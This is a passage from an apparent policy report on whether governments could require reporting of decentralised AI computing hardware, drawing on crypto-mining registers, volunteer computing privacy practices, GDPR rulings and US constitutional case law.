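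The authorities responded by collecting more data and proposing criminal penalties, within about a year of opening a register that invited miners to work legally. In July 2025 the energy ministry announced that it had compiled a second list, of mining equipment, with the tax service and the digital ministry, and had sent it to regions with restrictions on mining. In December 2025 the justice ministry proposed making unregistered mining a crime, with up to five years in prison for the most serious cases.

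Kazakhstan had a similar problem earlier. In late 2021 its energy ministry estimated that registered miners used about 600 MW, while unregistered miners might be using more than 1,200 MW. On these figures, registered miners used at most a third of the electricity that went to mining. The similarity to Russia's 30 per cent may be a coincidence, because that figure is a share of miners rather than electricity. Kazakhstan could make this estimate only because mining on this scale strained its grid. Inspectors closed more than 100 mining operations in early 2022.

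### China's ban and the map that lost track of it

The best-known map of Bitcoin mining comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. It relies on pools, which see the internet address of every member that connects to them:

1. Each participating pool looks up the country to which its members' addresses belong.
2. The pool adds up the hash rate for each country and passes the totals to Cambridge, without the addresses.
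3. Cambridge combines the totals from all participating pools.
4. It assumes that the rest of the world's miners are distributed in the same way.

The pools that took part accounted for only about a third of the world's mining, and several of them were Chinese in origin. If their members were not typical, the map was wrong for every country. The researchers also warned that some miners hide their location behind a VPN or similar service. Germany and Ireland had surprisingly large shares despite little sign of big mining sites, and Cambridge attributed much of this to redirected connections. Within China, so many connections appeared to come from Zhejiang province that the researchers spread its share over the other provinces.

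China's crackdown in 2021 showed how far the map could go wrong. The central government announced it in May, provinces closed mines in June, and a formal nationwide ban followed in September. Cambridge's figures for China moved as follows:

| Month | China's measured share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | About 75% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
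| January 2022 | 21% |

Much of the fall was real. The whole Bitcoin network's hash rate dropped by about half between May and early July, and miners then moved many machines abroad. Earthjustice notes that American mining expanded rapidly after the ban and cites an estimate that more than 38 per cent of the world's mining is in the United States. Cambridge's own figure for January 2022 was just under 38 per cent.

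But the industry could not have vanished completely and then rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. Cambridge's explanation was that many Chinese miners had continued in secret, at first making their connections appear to come from abroad. They later became less careful, or more confident, and showed up on the map again. The measurements were therefore least reliable during the two months when the ban appeared to have worked perfectly.

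These errors also affected the American estimates, because the EIA used Cambridge's figures to work out the national share. A coordinator of an AI network has the same information as a pool and would pass on the same errors. The errors would probably be small while members had nothing to hide, but would grow as soon as a government restricted or taxed them.

### How close is mining to AI work?

| | Bitcoin mining | Decentralised AI networks |
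|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Machines built only for mining | Gaming cards and data-centre chips with many other uses |
| Power draw | About 3.5 kW per machine, day and night | About 0.45 kW per gaming card, often for part of the day |
| Visibility to the electricity company | High for large sites, moderate for a home with several machines | Very low for a home with one card |
| Payment trail | Coins on a public ledger, usually through a pool | Money or tokens in some networks, nothing in volunteer projects |
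| Reason to register | Permission to operate, where the law requires it | None for most owners |

AI networks would be harder to survey in nearly every respect. A customs officer or inspector who finds a Bitcoin machine knows what it is for, but a list of gaming card owners would mostly contain people who play games. Many households once mined another currency, Ethereum, on the same cards. Counting them would have been a closer comparison, but Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, before the American survey and the Russian register began.

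The difference in electricity use is just as important. The American estimate of 10,275 MW, divided among the 82 companies on the survey list, comes to about 125 MW each. One form from an average company would have covered as much electricity use as 278,000 gaming cards. A government that surveyed card owners would have to process far more forms to cover the same amount of hardware.

Utilities can report large electricity users themselves, so governments don't have to find the owners. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that would add computing sites to Form 861, the agency's annual survey of the power industry. It also describes a federal decision that has utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. This works for mines and data centres, but utilities have no comparable way to identify a single gaming card.

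AI networks that pay their members might be as easy to trace as miners, but only through payments. Unpaid volunteers leave no payment trail and lack miners' main reason to register, which is to keep earning money legally. A network could give them a reason by refusing to send work to unregistered machines, but that would again require a coordinator willing and able to enforce the rule.

The procedural lesson from the United States carries over most directly, because the Paperwork Reduction Act would also apply to a federal agency's questions about AI hardware. An agency must normally invite comments for 60 days, but the decentralised training run for Pluralis-8B took only 40, so officials could not design a survey for a particular run after hearing about it. They would need a standing form, approved in advance and tested on the people who have to fill it in.

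The evidence from mining also favours starting with companies. The American agency was able to list 82 firms from public sources, and it could find the start-ups that coordinate AI networks in the same way. But these start-ups often know only what their members have declared, whereas a mining company usually controls the machines it reports on. A survey of the start-ups might therefore get a high response rate but poor information about individual machines.

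## What would the reports reveal about the people who own the machines?

A detailed report on a node could show where its owner lives, when they are at home, what costly hardware they have and how much it earns. Volunteer projects such as Folding@home manage without most of this information, so a reporting duty could make them collect it for the first time. For some purposes, officials would need only a country or a total.

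### What each field discloses

| Field | What it discloses alone | What it discloses in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Name | That this person takes part in a network | With an address, exactly which person of that name |
| Home address | That the household has hardware of interest | With a hardware model, what is worth stealing there |
| Internet address | The internet provider and a rough area | With the provider's records, the subscriber |
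| Hardware identifier | Little about the owner | With other lists, the same machine in several networks over several years |
| Running times | A daily rhythm at an unknown place | With an address, when the home is probably empty |
| Electricity use | Roughly how much hardware is running | With an address, which homes have unusually large amounts |
| Payment wallet | Payments on a public ledger | With a name, the owner's earnings and other transactions |

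Deleting the names would not make such a list anonymous. Suppose a marketplace has 60,000 machines. A tenth have a certain graphics card, a twentieth are in a certain country, and one in a hundred stops work every Thursday evening. If these facts are independent of each other, the number of machines that fit all three is

60,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 3.

A friend who plays online with the owner every Thursday could probably identify the owner's entry and would then learn everything else in it.

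### How running times show that a house is empty

Volunteer programs usually stop or slow down when the owner needs the machine, so a log of their activity can show when somebody was using the computer. For example, an owner might play games for three and a half hours on six evenings a week, with no fixed day off, and leave the graphics card to the network the rest of the time. The register would then hold the street address, the card model (an RTX 5090, which cost $1,999 at its launch in 2025) and the times when work started and stopped.

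One week the card works through three evenings without a pause. If the owner were at home and each evening were independent of the last, the chance of this would be

(1/7)³ = 1/343, or about 0.3 per cent.

After five evenings the chance would be about 1 in 17,000. The owner might be ill or tired of the game, but a burglar does not need certainty. The entry gives the address and the contents, and it suggests that nobody is there.

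A report that gave only the monthly total would reveal much less. In a normal 30-day month, the card works for the network an average of 21 hours a day, or 630 hours in total. If the owner is away for two weeks, the total rises to 16 × 21 + 14 × 24 = 672 hours. That is 7 per cent more, which a busy month at work could also explain, and the owner is probably home again by the time the report arrives. An official who wants to estimate computing would lose nothing, because they need only the monthly total.

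### What volunteer projects collect now

According to Folding@home's *Privacy*, the project stores a username, a team number, the names that volunteers give their machines, and a passkey. The passkey is a code calculated from an email address that the project then discards. The project stores no real names, postal addresses or payment details, and it deletes its web logs, which include internet addresses, after 30 days. Folding@home's *Rules & Policies* adds that the program reports the processor type, memory and graphics card model so the project can assign suitable work. The project publishes totals for this hardware but nothing about where a computer is.

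Folding@home could therefore report how many cards of each model it has and use recent internet addresses to estimate which countries they are in. It could not supply a list of owners, because anyone can take part under the username "anonymous".

Many independent volunteer projects use the free software BOINC, and each has its own privacy policy. CERN's project, LHC@home, asks for a username and an email address and receives the machine's hardware specifications, according to its *Are any of my personal data sent to CERN*. Einstein@Home, an astrophysics project of Germany's Max Planck Society, has a more detailed policy. Volunteers may add their country and postcode to a public profile. They may also publish a list of their computers, from which the project removes internet addresses and time zones. The project keeps log files for seven days, or longer if it first removes the internet addresses.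 It gives personal data to authorities only when the law requires it or after attacks on its network.

BOINC already has something close to the hardware identifier that a register would need. BOINC's *Host identification* describes how the program combines the computer's MAC address (a number that identifies its network hardware) with the location of BOINC's data folder to make a hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Each project hashes this code again with the owner's email address and exports the result, so that leaderboard sites can add up a computer's work across projects. The identifier is not fully reliable, because moving BOINC to a different folder changes it, and the developers have found no hardware number that works on every computer.

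Somebody who knew the owner's email address and the folder name could also work out the MAC address from the hash by trying every possibility. There are 2⁴⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible MAC addresses, and a fast gaming card can calculate more than 10¹¹ hashes of this kind per second, so the search would take about an hour and a half at two hashes per address. A register that stored hashed serial numbers could have the same weakness unless it added a secret key to the calculation.

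### What BOINC changed in 2018

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. BOINC's *Release Notes* describe the server software released in response, which let projects ask for consent, display terms of use and offer account deletion. These features are off until a project switches them on. BOINC's *GDPR Compliance* explains that a project can then either erase a departing volunteer's records or overwrite the personal details with nonsense. Not every project has switched on account deletion. In August 2024 GPUGRID volunteers still had to ask an administrator to delete an account, according to the forum thread *for FIVE years now GpuGrid violates EU regs* (2024).

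The change volunteers noticed most came on 17 December 2018, when Einstein@Home began sending statistics to outside leaderboards only for people who had agreed to it. The default was not to share. In the comments under Einstein@Home's *GDPR* (2018), one volunteer reported that a team's listing on BOINCstats had shrunk from more than 800 people to 43. Another counted fewer than ten participants from Argentina, down from about a thousand.

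Many volunteers had missed the notice, so these figures measure inattention as much as a wish for privacy. Some volunteers were angry that their scores had disappeared, and one withdrew dozens of machines until the scores returned. Even so, the episode suggests that an opt-in register would start nearly empty.

### When are the data personal under European law?

The GDPR applies to information relating to identified or identifiable people, not companies, so a report about a firm's servers raises fewer problems than one about a PC in a bedroom. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, interprets this broadly. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a person is identified once somebody can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, even without a name. The board gives the MAC address as an example of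 a device identifier that can lead to the user. A gaming card's serial number could do the same. The guidelines are a draft, open for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

Patrick Breyer sued to stop German federal websites from storing their visitors' internet addresses. Many home connections receive a new address each time they go online, and only the internet provider knows who had which address. In its *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such an address is personal data for a website operator with legal means of identifying the visitor through the provider. The court noted that German law seemed to let operators do this with the authorities' help, particularly after a cyberattack. An agency that could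 demand a provider's records would also have such means, so the internet addresses in its register would be personal data.

A coordinator might try to avoid this by sending codes instead of names to the agency and keeping the key. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned a similar arrangement. An EU body that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people behind the codes. The EU body still had to tell people about the transfer when it collected their comments, because it could identify them itself.

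Coded reports would therefore still be personal data for the coordinator, which would have to tell owners when they signed up that the agency would receive them. Whether the reports were also personal data for the agency would depend on its powers. The EDPB considers that if the law gives somebody access to the missing information, they have a realistic means of identifying people. An agency that could demand the key would thus hold personal data from the start. If it could not get the key, the reports might be anonymous, but the agency could not use them to find an owner who had broken the rules.

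The European Commission has proposed changing the definition of personal data so that it depends more explicitly on who holds the data. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the draft circulated among governments in May dropped it. Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026) reports that one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators also opposed it. As of July 2026, the existing definition looked likely to survive.

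### What the law would require of a reporting duty

Under the GDPR, anyone who collects personal data needs a legal basis. Consent is a poor fit for a compulsory report, because people must be able to refuse without suffering for it. A coordinator would more naturally rely on a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU law or a member state's law and be proportionate to its aim. An American reporting rule would therefore not be enough by itself.

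The principle of data minimisation limits a report to what its purpose requires. An official checking a model against a compute threshold needs only one total for the whole network. Export controls and grid planning require more detail, but a form with all seven fields in the table would be hard to justify for any of these purposes.

Storage limits require the holder to delete or anonymise personal data once the data have served their purpose. A quarterly report based on raw logs would force Folding@home to keep its logs three times as long as it does now, and Einstein@Home about 13 times as long. The projects could avoid this by calculating a total each week and then deleting the log. By contrast, EU rules against money laundering make firms keep identity and transaction records for at least five years after a customer leaves.

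An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation has to describe what it will do with the data, explain why a less intrusive method would not work, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. A national list of home addresses and the times that machines run there would very probably need an assessment. A start-up could pay a lawyer to write it, but a few hobbyists running a network might shut it down instead.

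### Networks that use a blockchain

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), which the board completed in July, raise a concern similar to the Blockchain Association's warning about permanent payment histories. They treat the codes that identify users on a blockchain as personal data if somebody could realistically link them to a person. The board strongly discourages storing personal data on the chain as readable text, and it does not accept the difficulty of deleting entries as an excuse for breaking the law.

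Its preferred design keeps the details in an ordinary database and puts only a proof of their existence on the chain. The proof can be either a hash made with a secret key or a commitment (a code that fixes a value without revealing it). If the holder deletes the original data and the key, the proof left on the chain should no longer be traceable to anyone. A network that had to record its members' locations could use this design and still honour deletion requests.

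The guidelines are also relevant to who would file a report. If the operators of a public blockchain make real decisions about how it handles data, they may share legal responsibility, and the board encourages them to form a consortium or another legal entity. That entity would be responsible for data protection, and a reporting duty could be placed on it too. But the board has no power to make a peer-to-peer network create one.

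### Theft, leaks and other uses

Public bodies have failed to keep comparable registers private. In June 2022 California's Department of Justice exposed the names, home addresses and birth dates of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. The department had meant to publish statistics, but its new website also let visitors download the records behind them. In 2015 the American government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people.

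The closest parallel to a leak of such a register is the 2020 theft of customer records from Ledger, a private French company that sells devices for protecting cryptocurrency keys. Somebody later posted the names, postal addresses and telephone numbers of about 272,000 customers online, and customers then received fraudulent messages and threats. Criminals could also use a register of AI hardware to find out who has something valuable at home, although a thief would have to carry a graphics card out of the house rather than transfer cryptocurrency in minutes. With a list of internet addresses and card models, hackers could choose which computers to break into remotely for their computing power.

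Officials may also find new uses for a register. The terms of the American mining survey allowed this. A tax office could search the register for hosts who had not declared their rental income, and the police could ask for the running times of a suspect's computer. The GDPR forbids uses incompatible with the original purpose, but a later law can add exceptions.

These risks could discourage people from taking part, especially unpaid volunteers, who lose nothing by leaving. There is little evidence on how many would leave. A network with more volunteers than it can use, as Pluralis had in 2026, could lose many of them and still fill its places. The register might suffer more than the network, because owners with something to hide have the strongest reason to switch to a network that does not report.

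### Ways to report less

Each of these dangers has a partial remedy, and several remedies are already in use for other purposes.

| Remedy | Danger it reduces | What officials give up | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report totals only | Theft of a list of homes | The ability to check individual machines | In use for Folding@home's hardware statistics and Cambridge's mining map |
| Leave details with the coordinator | One large target, and easy reuse by other agencies | Immediate access | Projects already hold such records; a duty built on them is only a proposal |
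| Give the country, not the address | Burglary and surveillance | Inspections and local grid planning | Address lookups are in use; researchers have tested timed signals on a few data-centre chips |
| Exempt small owners | Intrusion into ordinary homes | Networks made up of small machines | In force for Russian miners; a proposal for AI hardware |
| Delete records early | The amount a thief can take | Later audits | In use at Folding@home and Einstein@Home |
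| Prove the region cryptographically | Disclosure of the exact position | The exact position | The mathematics exists; a version for home AI hardware is only a proposal |

**Totals** protect people only if the group is large enough. If a report gives the combined running time of a village's only two nodes, each owner can subtract their own hours to learn the other's. The EDPB warns that totals can reveal individuals in this way. A rule could require at least ten machines in each published group, with villages merged until they reach that number. The agency should also keep the underlying records away from the website that shows the totals, to avoid a leak like the Californian one.

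If the coordinator keeps the details, a thief has to break into many small databases to get what one national register would have held. But a start-up may protect its database less well than a government would. Officials could ask for single entries when they had reason to suspect a false report, much as Einstein@Home already hands over data when the law requires it. This arrangement is impossible without a coordinator, and it works badly if logs are deleted very early. If logs are kept for seven days, an official who doubts a quarterly figure can check only the final week.

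A **cryptographic proof** of region would go further by hiding the exact location even from the official. It relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. In outline, it would work like this:

1. A secure device measures the machine's position and signs the result.
2. The machine sends the official a commitment to that position.
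3. It adds a proof that the hidden position carries a valid signature and lies inside the permitted region.
4. The official checks the proof and records only that the machine is in the region.

Some blockchains already use zero-knowledge proofs to hide who is paying whom. For location, the weak point is the first step, because false satellite signals would produce a valid proof of a false position. The secure device used in that step is still a proposal.

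Even timed signals, which show only a wide area, involve personal data if the server's operator could legally trace the machine's internet address to a subscriber. The operator could record the country and delete the address as soon as the check was over.

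## Would courts allow such a duty?

No court has ruled on a duty to report AI hardware, its location or its use. The lawsuit over the American mining survey came closest, but it ended before the judge reached any constitutional question. A court would therefore have to reason from cases about banks, hotels, phones and membership lists. The American cases favour a short, regular report that a company files about its business much more than a system that records what happens in private homes. European case law supports the same distinction.

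### Bank reports and hotel registers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches of their "persons, houses, papers, and effects". A demand for records can count as a search even if no officer enters a building.

The government would probably first cite California Bankers Association v. Shultz, a 1974 Supreme Court case. A federal law made banks report cash transactions above $10,000, with the customer's name, address, occupation and social security number. The Court upheld the duty, although banks had to collect some of this information only because the government wanted it. It applied a three-part test from 1950, which requires that the agency has authority to ask, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

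A start-up that reports how many graphics cards its network has is in much the same position as those banks. Shultz is a weaker precedent for a duty that reaches individuals. The Court ruled on the banks' rights but not their customers', because none of the customers who sued had shown that they made a reportable transaction. Two of the six justices in the majority, without whose votes the banks would have won, also warned that extending the reports significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions, since people's payments can reveal their beliefs and associations.

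Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) concerned a city law that required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the requirement to show the register on demand because owners could not have a neutral person review the demand before they faced punishment. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the register. A law could therefore probably require a coordinator to keep records of its nodes, provided that the coordinator could contest a demand for them in court. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but it named only four: alcohol, firearms, junkyards and mineral mining.

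A 2019 case in a federal trial court, Airbnb v. City of New York, involved a business closer to a marketplace for home graphics cards. New York City had passed a law requiring Airbnb and similar platforms to submit details of all their hosts every month, including names, addresses and rental income. The judge blocked the law before it took effect, finding that the platforms had a privacy interest of their own in their customer records and that a blanket monthly demand, made without suspicion of anyone, was probably unreasonable. A marketplace such as Salad also rents out spare capacity in people's homes, so a monthly list of its hosts and their addresses would face the same objection. The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts, and the two sides later settled on a narrower reporting duty. The government could also argue that a count of machines by country reveals far less than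 the list New York wanted.

### Phone location and the yearly form

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records from phone companies. Until then, the government had often relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a company.

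The latest decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), goes further. After a 2019 robbery in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google hand over the locations of all phones within 150 metres of the scene during the hour around the crime. The Court held on 29 June that this was a search. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the vote was 6–3 and that Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the suspect had no expectation of privacy. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that Carpenter had covered days or months of data, whereas this case concerned a few hours. The majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

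Node owners could use much of the Court's reasoning. According to the syllabus, the Court's official summary, police could use Google's records to reconstruct the past movements of any number of people with almost no effort. The Court also rejected the argument that users gave up their privacy by turning on the location service. A coordinator's log of when and where each home machine was active likewise covers everyone, and officials could search it for past activity.

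The Court refused to make protection depend on the amount of data, so the government cannot rely on the fact that a yearly form contains only one address, while Google's service recorded a position about every two minutes, or about 263,000 a year. It would do better to argue that the two kinds of information differ. A phone goes with its owner to the doctor, to church and to political meetings, while a desktop PC stays in one room, and the government already has most people's home addresses from their tax returns. The Court also stressed that phones are indispensable to modern life and that Google repeatedly prompts users to turn the service on, whereas nobody needs to join a computing network.

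These answers work for a form that lists an address and hardware, but not for continuous monitoring, because a record of running times can show when the owner is at home. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), police pointed a heat detector at a house from the street to look for lamps used to grow marijuana. The detector showed only that parts of the house were unusually warm, but the Supreme Court still ruled that using it was a search because it revealed something about the inside of a home. Software that reads a graphics card's sensors and reports whether the card is training a model would reveal more than that.

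A search can still be lawful if it is reasonable. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that collecting smart-meter readings of each home's electricity use every 15 minutes in Naperville, Illinois, was a search. The court allowed it because the city used the readings to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone, but warned that shorter intervals or easier access for the police could change the result. A reporting duty meant for grid planning would therefore be easier to defend than the same duty meant to catch people who evade a compute threshold.

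Checking a machine's location with timed signals falls somewhere in between. A result that shows only the country is much less precise than Google's 20 metres. But if a server repeats the check every hour, the results also show when the machine was switched on.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

The best American test of mass reporting by small entities is the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. From January 2024, companies had to tell the Treasury who controlled them or owned at least a quarter of them, and give each person's name, date of birth, address and identity document. They had 30 days to report any change. The act exempted companies with more than 20 employees and over $5 million in sales, whereas many AI rules exempt small developers.

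Small businesses sued, and several trial courts ruled against the act or blocked it. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld it in the Eleventh Circuit's *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025). The judges applied Shultz and called the act a "uniform and limited reporting requirement". Officials had no discretion over who had to file, and the reports were no more detailed than those of the banks in 1974. The judges also pointed to the act's privacy safeguards:

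- Only certain agencies can see the data, on request and in defined circumstances.
- The Treasury must protect the data against leaks.
- A government auditor regularly checks how the Treasury uses them.

A register of AI hardware with the same safeguards would have a good chance of being upheld in that court. However, the plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole and is hard to win. Individual companies can still argue that the act is unconstitutional in their own case. The plaintiffs also did not develop an argument about free speech or self-incrimination on appeal, so the judges did not consider either issue.

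The case also raised the question of whether the law fell within Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states, which matters for volunteers. Congress can pass a law only under a power the Constitution gives it, and this was the power at issue. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that companies are commercial by nature and that anonymous dealings affect the national economy. The plaintiffs could not name one covered entity that did no business, and this counted against them.

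A volunteer network might have thousands of individual members who sell nothing and earn nothing. They could challenge the duty by citing United States v. Lopez (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity. The government would reply with Gonzales v. Raich (2005), in which the Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use because all such growing, taken together, affects the national market. Donated computing replaces computing that somebody would otherwise have to buy, and it crosses state lines over the internet, so the government has the better argument.

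Little of the duty remains. The Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies in March 2025, nine months before the appeals court upheld the act. The final rule took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Under the rule, only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States may still have to file, and they report only their foreign owners. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the register, will also delete the information Americans had already submitted.

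Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told* reports that the challengers still wanted the Supreme Court to strike down the act so that no future administration could revive the duty for American companies. West Virginia and 24 other states filed a brief, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *National Small Business United v. Scott Bessent* (2026). On the first day of its new term in October, the Court refused to hear this case and a related one, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026).

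A refusal to hear the case leaves the act on the books, but it does not mean that the justices agree with the ruling, which binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The law firm Buchalter (2025) saw no legal obstacle to a later administration reinstating the duty, which would then apply to more than 33 million companies. A mass register can therefore survive in court, be dropped for political reasons and return after an election.

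### Membership lists and code as speech

A list of the people in a network is also a membership list, so the First Amendment's protection of speech and association is relevant. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the state demanded the names and addresses of all the civil rights organisation's local members. Members whose names had become public earlier had lost their jobs and received threats. The Supreme Court held that the organisation could keep its list secret.

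Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021) is more useful to objectors because it did not depend on proof of such threats. California required charities to report their largest donors, and about 60,000 charities renewed their registration each year. The state said it needed the names to detect fraud, but it had hardly ever used them and had accidentally published nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3, holding that a state must tailor such a demand to its aim, even when the aim is important. California could have asked individual charities for the names when it investigated them.

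A compulsory list of every node owner would have the same weakness if officials needed only a few of the entries. Some members also join for political reasons. For example, a person who contributes a graphics card to Nous Research's "censorship-resistant" network may be supporting a cause.

Most networks, though, look more like a business or a hobby than a campaign. In a 1989 case about a Dallas dance hall, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect a general right to meet for recreation. Someone who rents out a gaming PC would struggle to claim more protection than the dance hall's patrons. The objection also no longer applies if the coordinator reports totals without names.

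In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but American export rules classed such programs as weapons and required a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal trial judge ruled that source code is speech. Three years later an appeals panel agreed and held that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision. Another appeals court also treated source code as protected speech in 2000.

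These cases protect people who publish programs more than people who run them. A government can argue that training a model on a graphics card is conduct rather than speech, and that requiring a report on it restricts no speech. An appeals court accepted a similar distinction in 2001, when it upheld an order against posting code that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the code's function.

The objection is much stronger if a law puts the duty on whoever publishes a network's software. A volunteer who posts open-source code would have to file reports about strangers or add a reporting function to the program. Apple argued in 2016 that forcing it to write code to unlock a suspect's iPhone would be compelled speech, but the FBI dropped its request before any court of appeal considered the argument.

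A reporting duty can count as compelled speech. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because this forced them to state opinions on controversial subjects. Courts are much more tolerant of duties to report plain facts, such as chip counts and operating hours. A form that also required a coordinator to assess how dangerous its model was would be easier to challenge in court.

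### When a report would be a confession

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give evidence against themselves. It is no obstacle to a reporting duty while taking part in a network is legal. It would become an obstacle if a law banned some training runs, as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would, and also required the participants to register.

Marchetti v. United States (1968) involved a tax on professional gamblers, who had to register with the federal government. Almost every state banned this kind of gambling, and tax officials gave the registrations to prosecutors. The Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler who refused to register because doing so would expose him to prosecution. The tax remained valid. Russian cryptocurrency miners in regions with a mining ban faced the same dilemma.

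The government has several replies. Companies and other organised groups cannot claim this right at all, so a start-up would have to file even if its report exposed a crime. For individuals who run a business, there is the "required records" exception. It applies when

- the rule is meant to regulate an activity and not to uncover crimes,
- the records are of a kind that the person would normally keep, and
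- the records have a public character, as business records kept under a regulation do.

The accounts of someone who rents out a dozen servers would probably meet these conditions. The exception is a poor fit for a teenager who lends a gaming card to a network, because the teenager normally keeps no records of it.

A duty is also easier for the government to defend if it covers everyone, not only suspects. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that made drivers stop after an accident and give their names, partly because most drivers who do so have committed no crime. The government could cite that case to defend a register of all large owners of AI hardware, but a register limited to participants in forbidden training runs would resemble the gamblers' register.

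Congress has already solved this problem for a federal register of certain firearms. The Court applied the same reasoning to that register on the day it decided Marchetti. Congress then rewrote the law so that prosecutors could not use a registration against the person who filed it for earlier or simultaneous offences, and the Court upheld it in 1971. A compute register could include the same protection, though it would then be less useful for prosecuting those who filed.

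### State "right to compute" laws

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to explicitly protect computing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government actions that restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The act defines such an interest as one "of the highest order" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. This test is close to the strictest that American courts apply. Computing resources include practically all hardware and software, so the act covers a gaming PC as well as a data centre.

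Whether a reporting duty counts as a restriction under the act is open to argument. The act covers laws, permits, conditions and administrative practices that restrict the "common or intended use" of a computer. A state could argue that an owner who files a form once a year can still use the machine for anything lawful. The owner could reply that the form is a condition of use if running an unregistered node is an offence. The owner would also have to show that the duty infringed the rights to property and free expression.

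Supporters of these laws read them broadly. *Right to Compute Explained*, by the policy advocates Barkley and Chinault, gives the example of a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. It also objects to rules that burden small businesses merely for using software. Requiring a licence is a much heavier restriction than requiring a report, but the objection about small businesses suggests that Barkley and Chinault would oppose a reporting duty too.

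Other states have been slow to follow. Barkley and Chinault list Montana's act as the only one in force, alongside bills in Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire. The New Hampshire bill was based on a model text from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative policy group, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*. The state's House passed it in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, as the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* adds that a bill in Idaho failed in committee and that South Dakota was considering one. The article describes such laws as an obstacle to states and cities that want to regulate AI.

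None of these laws could stop a federal duty. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Montana's act also applies only to state and local bodies and expressly does not preempt federal laws. A state can still make a federal register harder to run by refusing to help. In Printz v. United States (1997), a case about background checks on gun buyers, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order local police to carry out a federal programme. If a state refused, the federal government would have to collect the reports with its own staff.

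Even within Montana, the act mainly limits agencies, counties and cities. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could pass a reporting duty that overrides it. However, the act declares that the right to compute follows from the state constitution. If Montana's courts agreed, the legislature could not remove the right so easily.

### Europe: necessity and general retention

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. A law can limit these rights only if the limits are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The EU's Court of Justice has applied this test many times to laws that make telecoms companies store data about all their customers. In 2014 it struck down an EU directive that required them to keep records of calls and internet connections for six months to two years.

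In October 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that governments cannot order the general and indiscriminate storage of traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, brought one of the cases behind the ruling. Governments can order such storage when their country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. Governments can also order storage for particular groups of people or places, and they have more freedom to order the storage of internet addresses and basic identity data.

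A permanent log of when and where every home node was active would resemble the storage that the Court rejected. A government might argue that dangerous AI threatens national security, but it would need evidence of a specific threat. The order would also have to expire, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent register.

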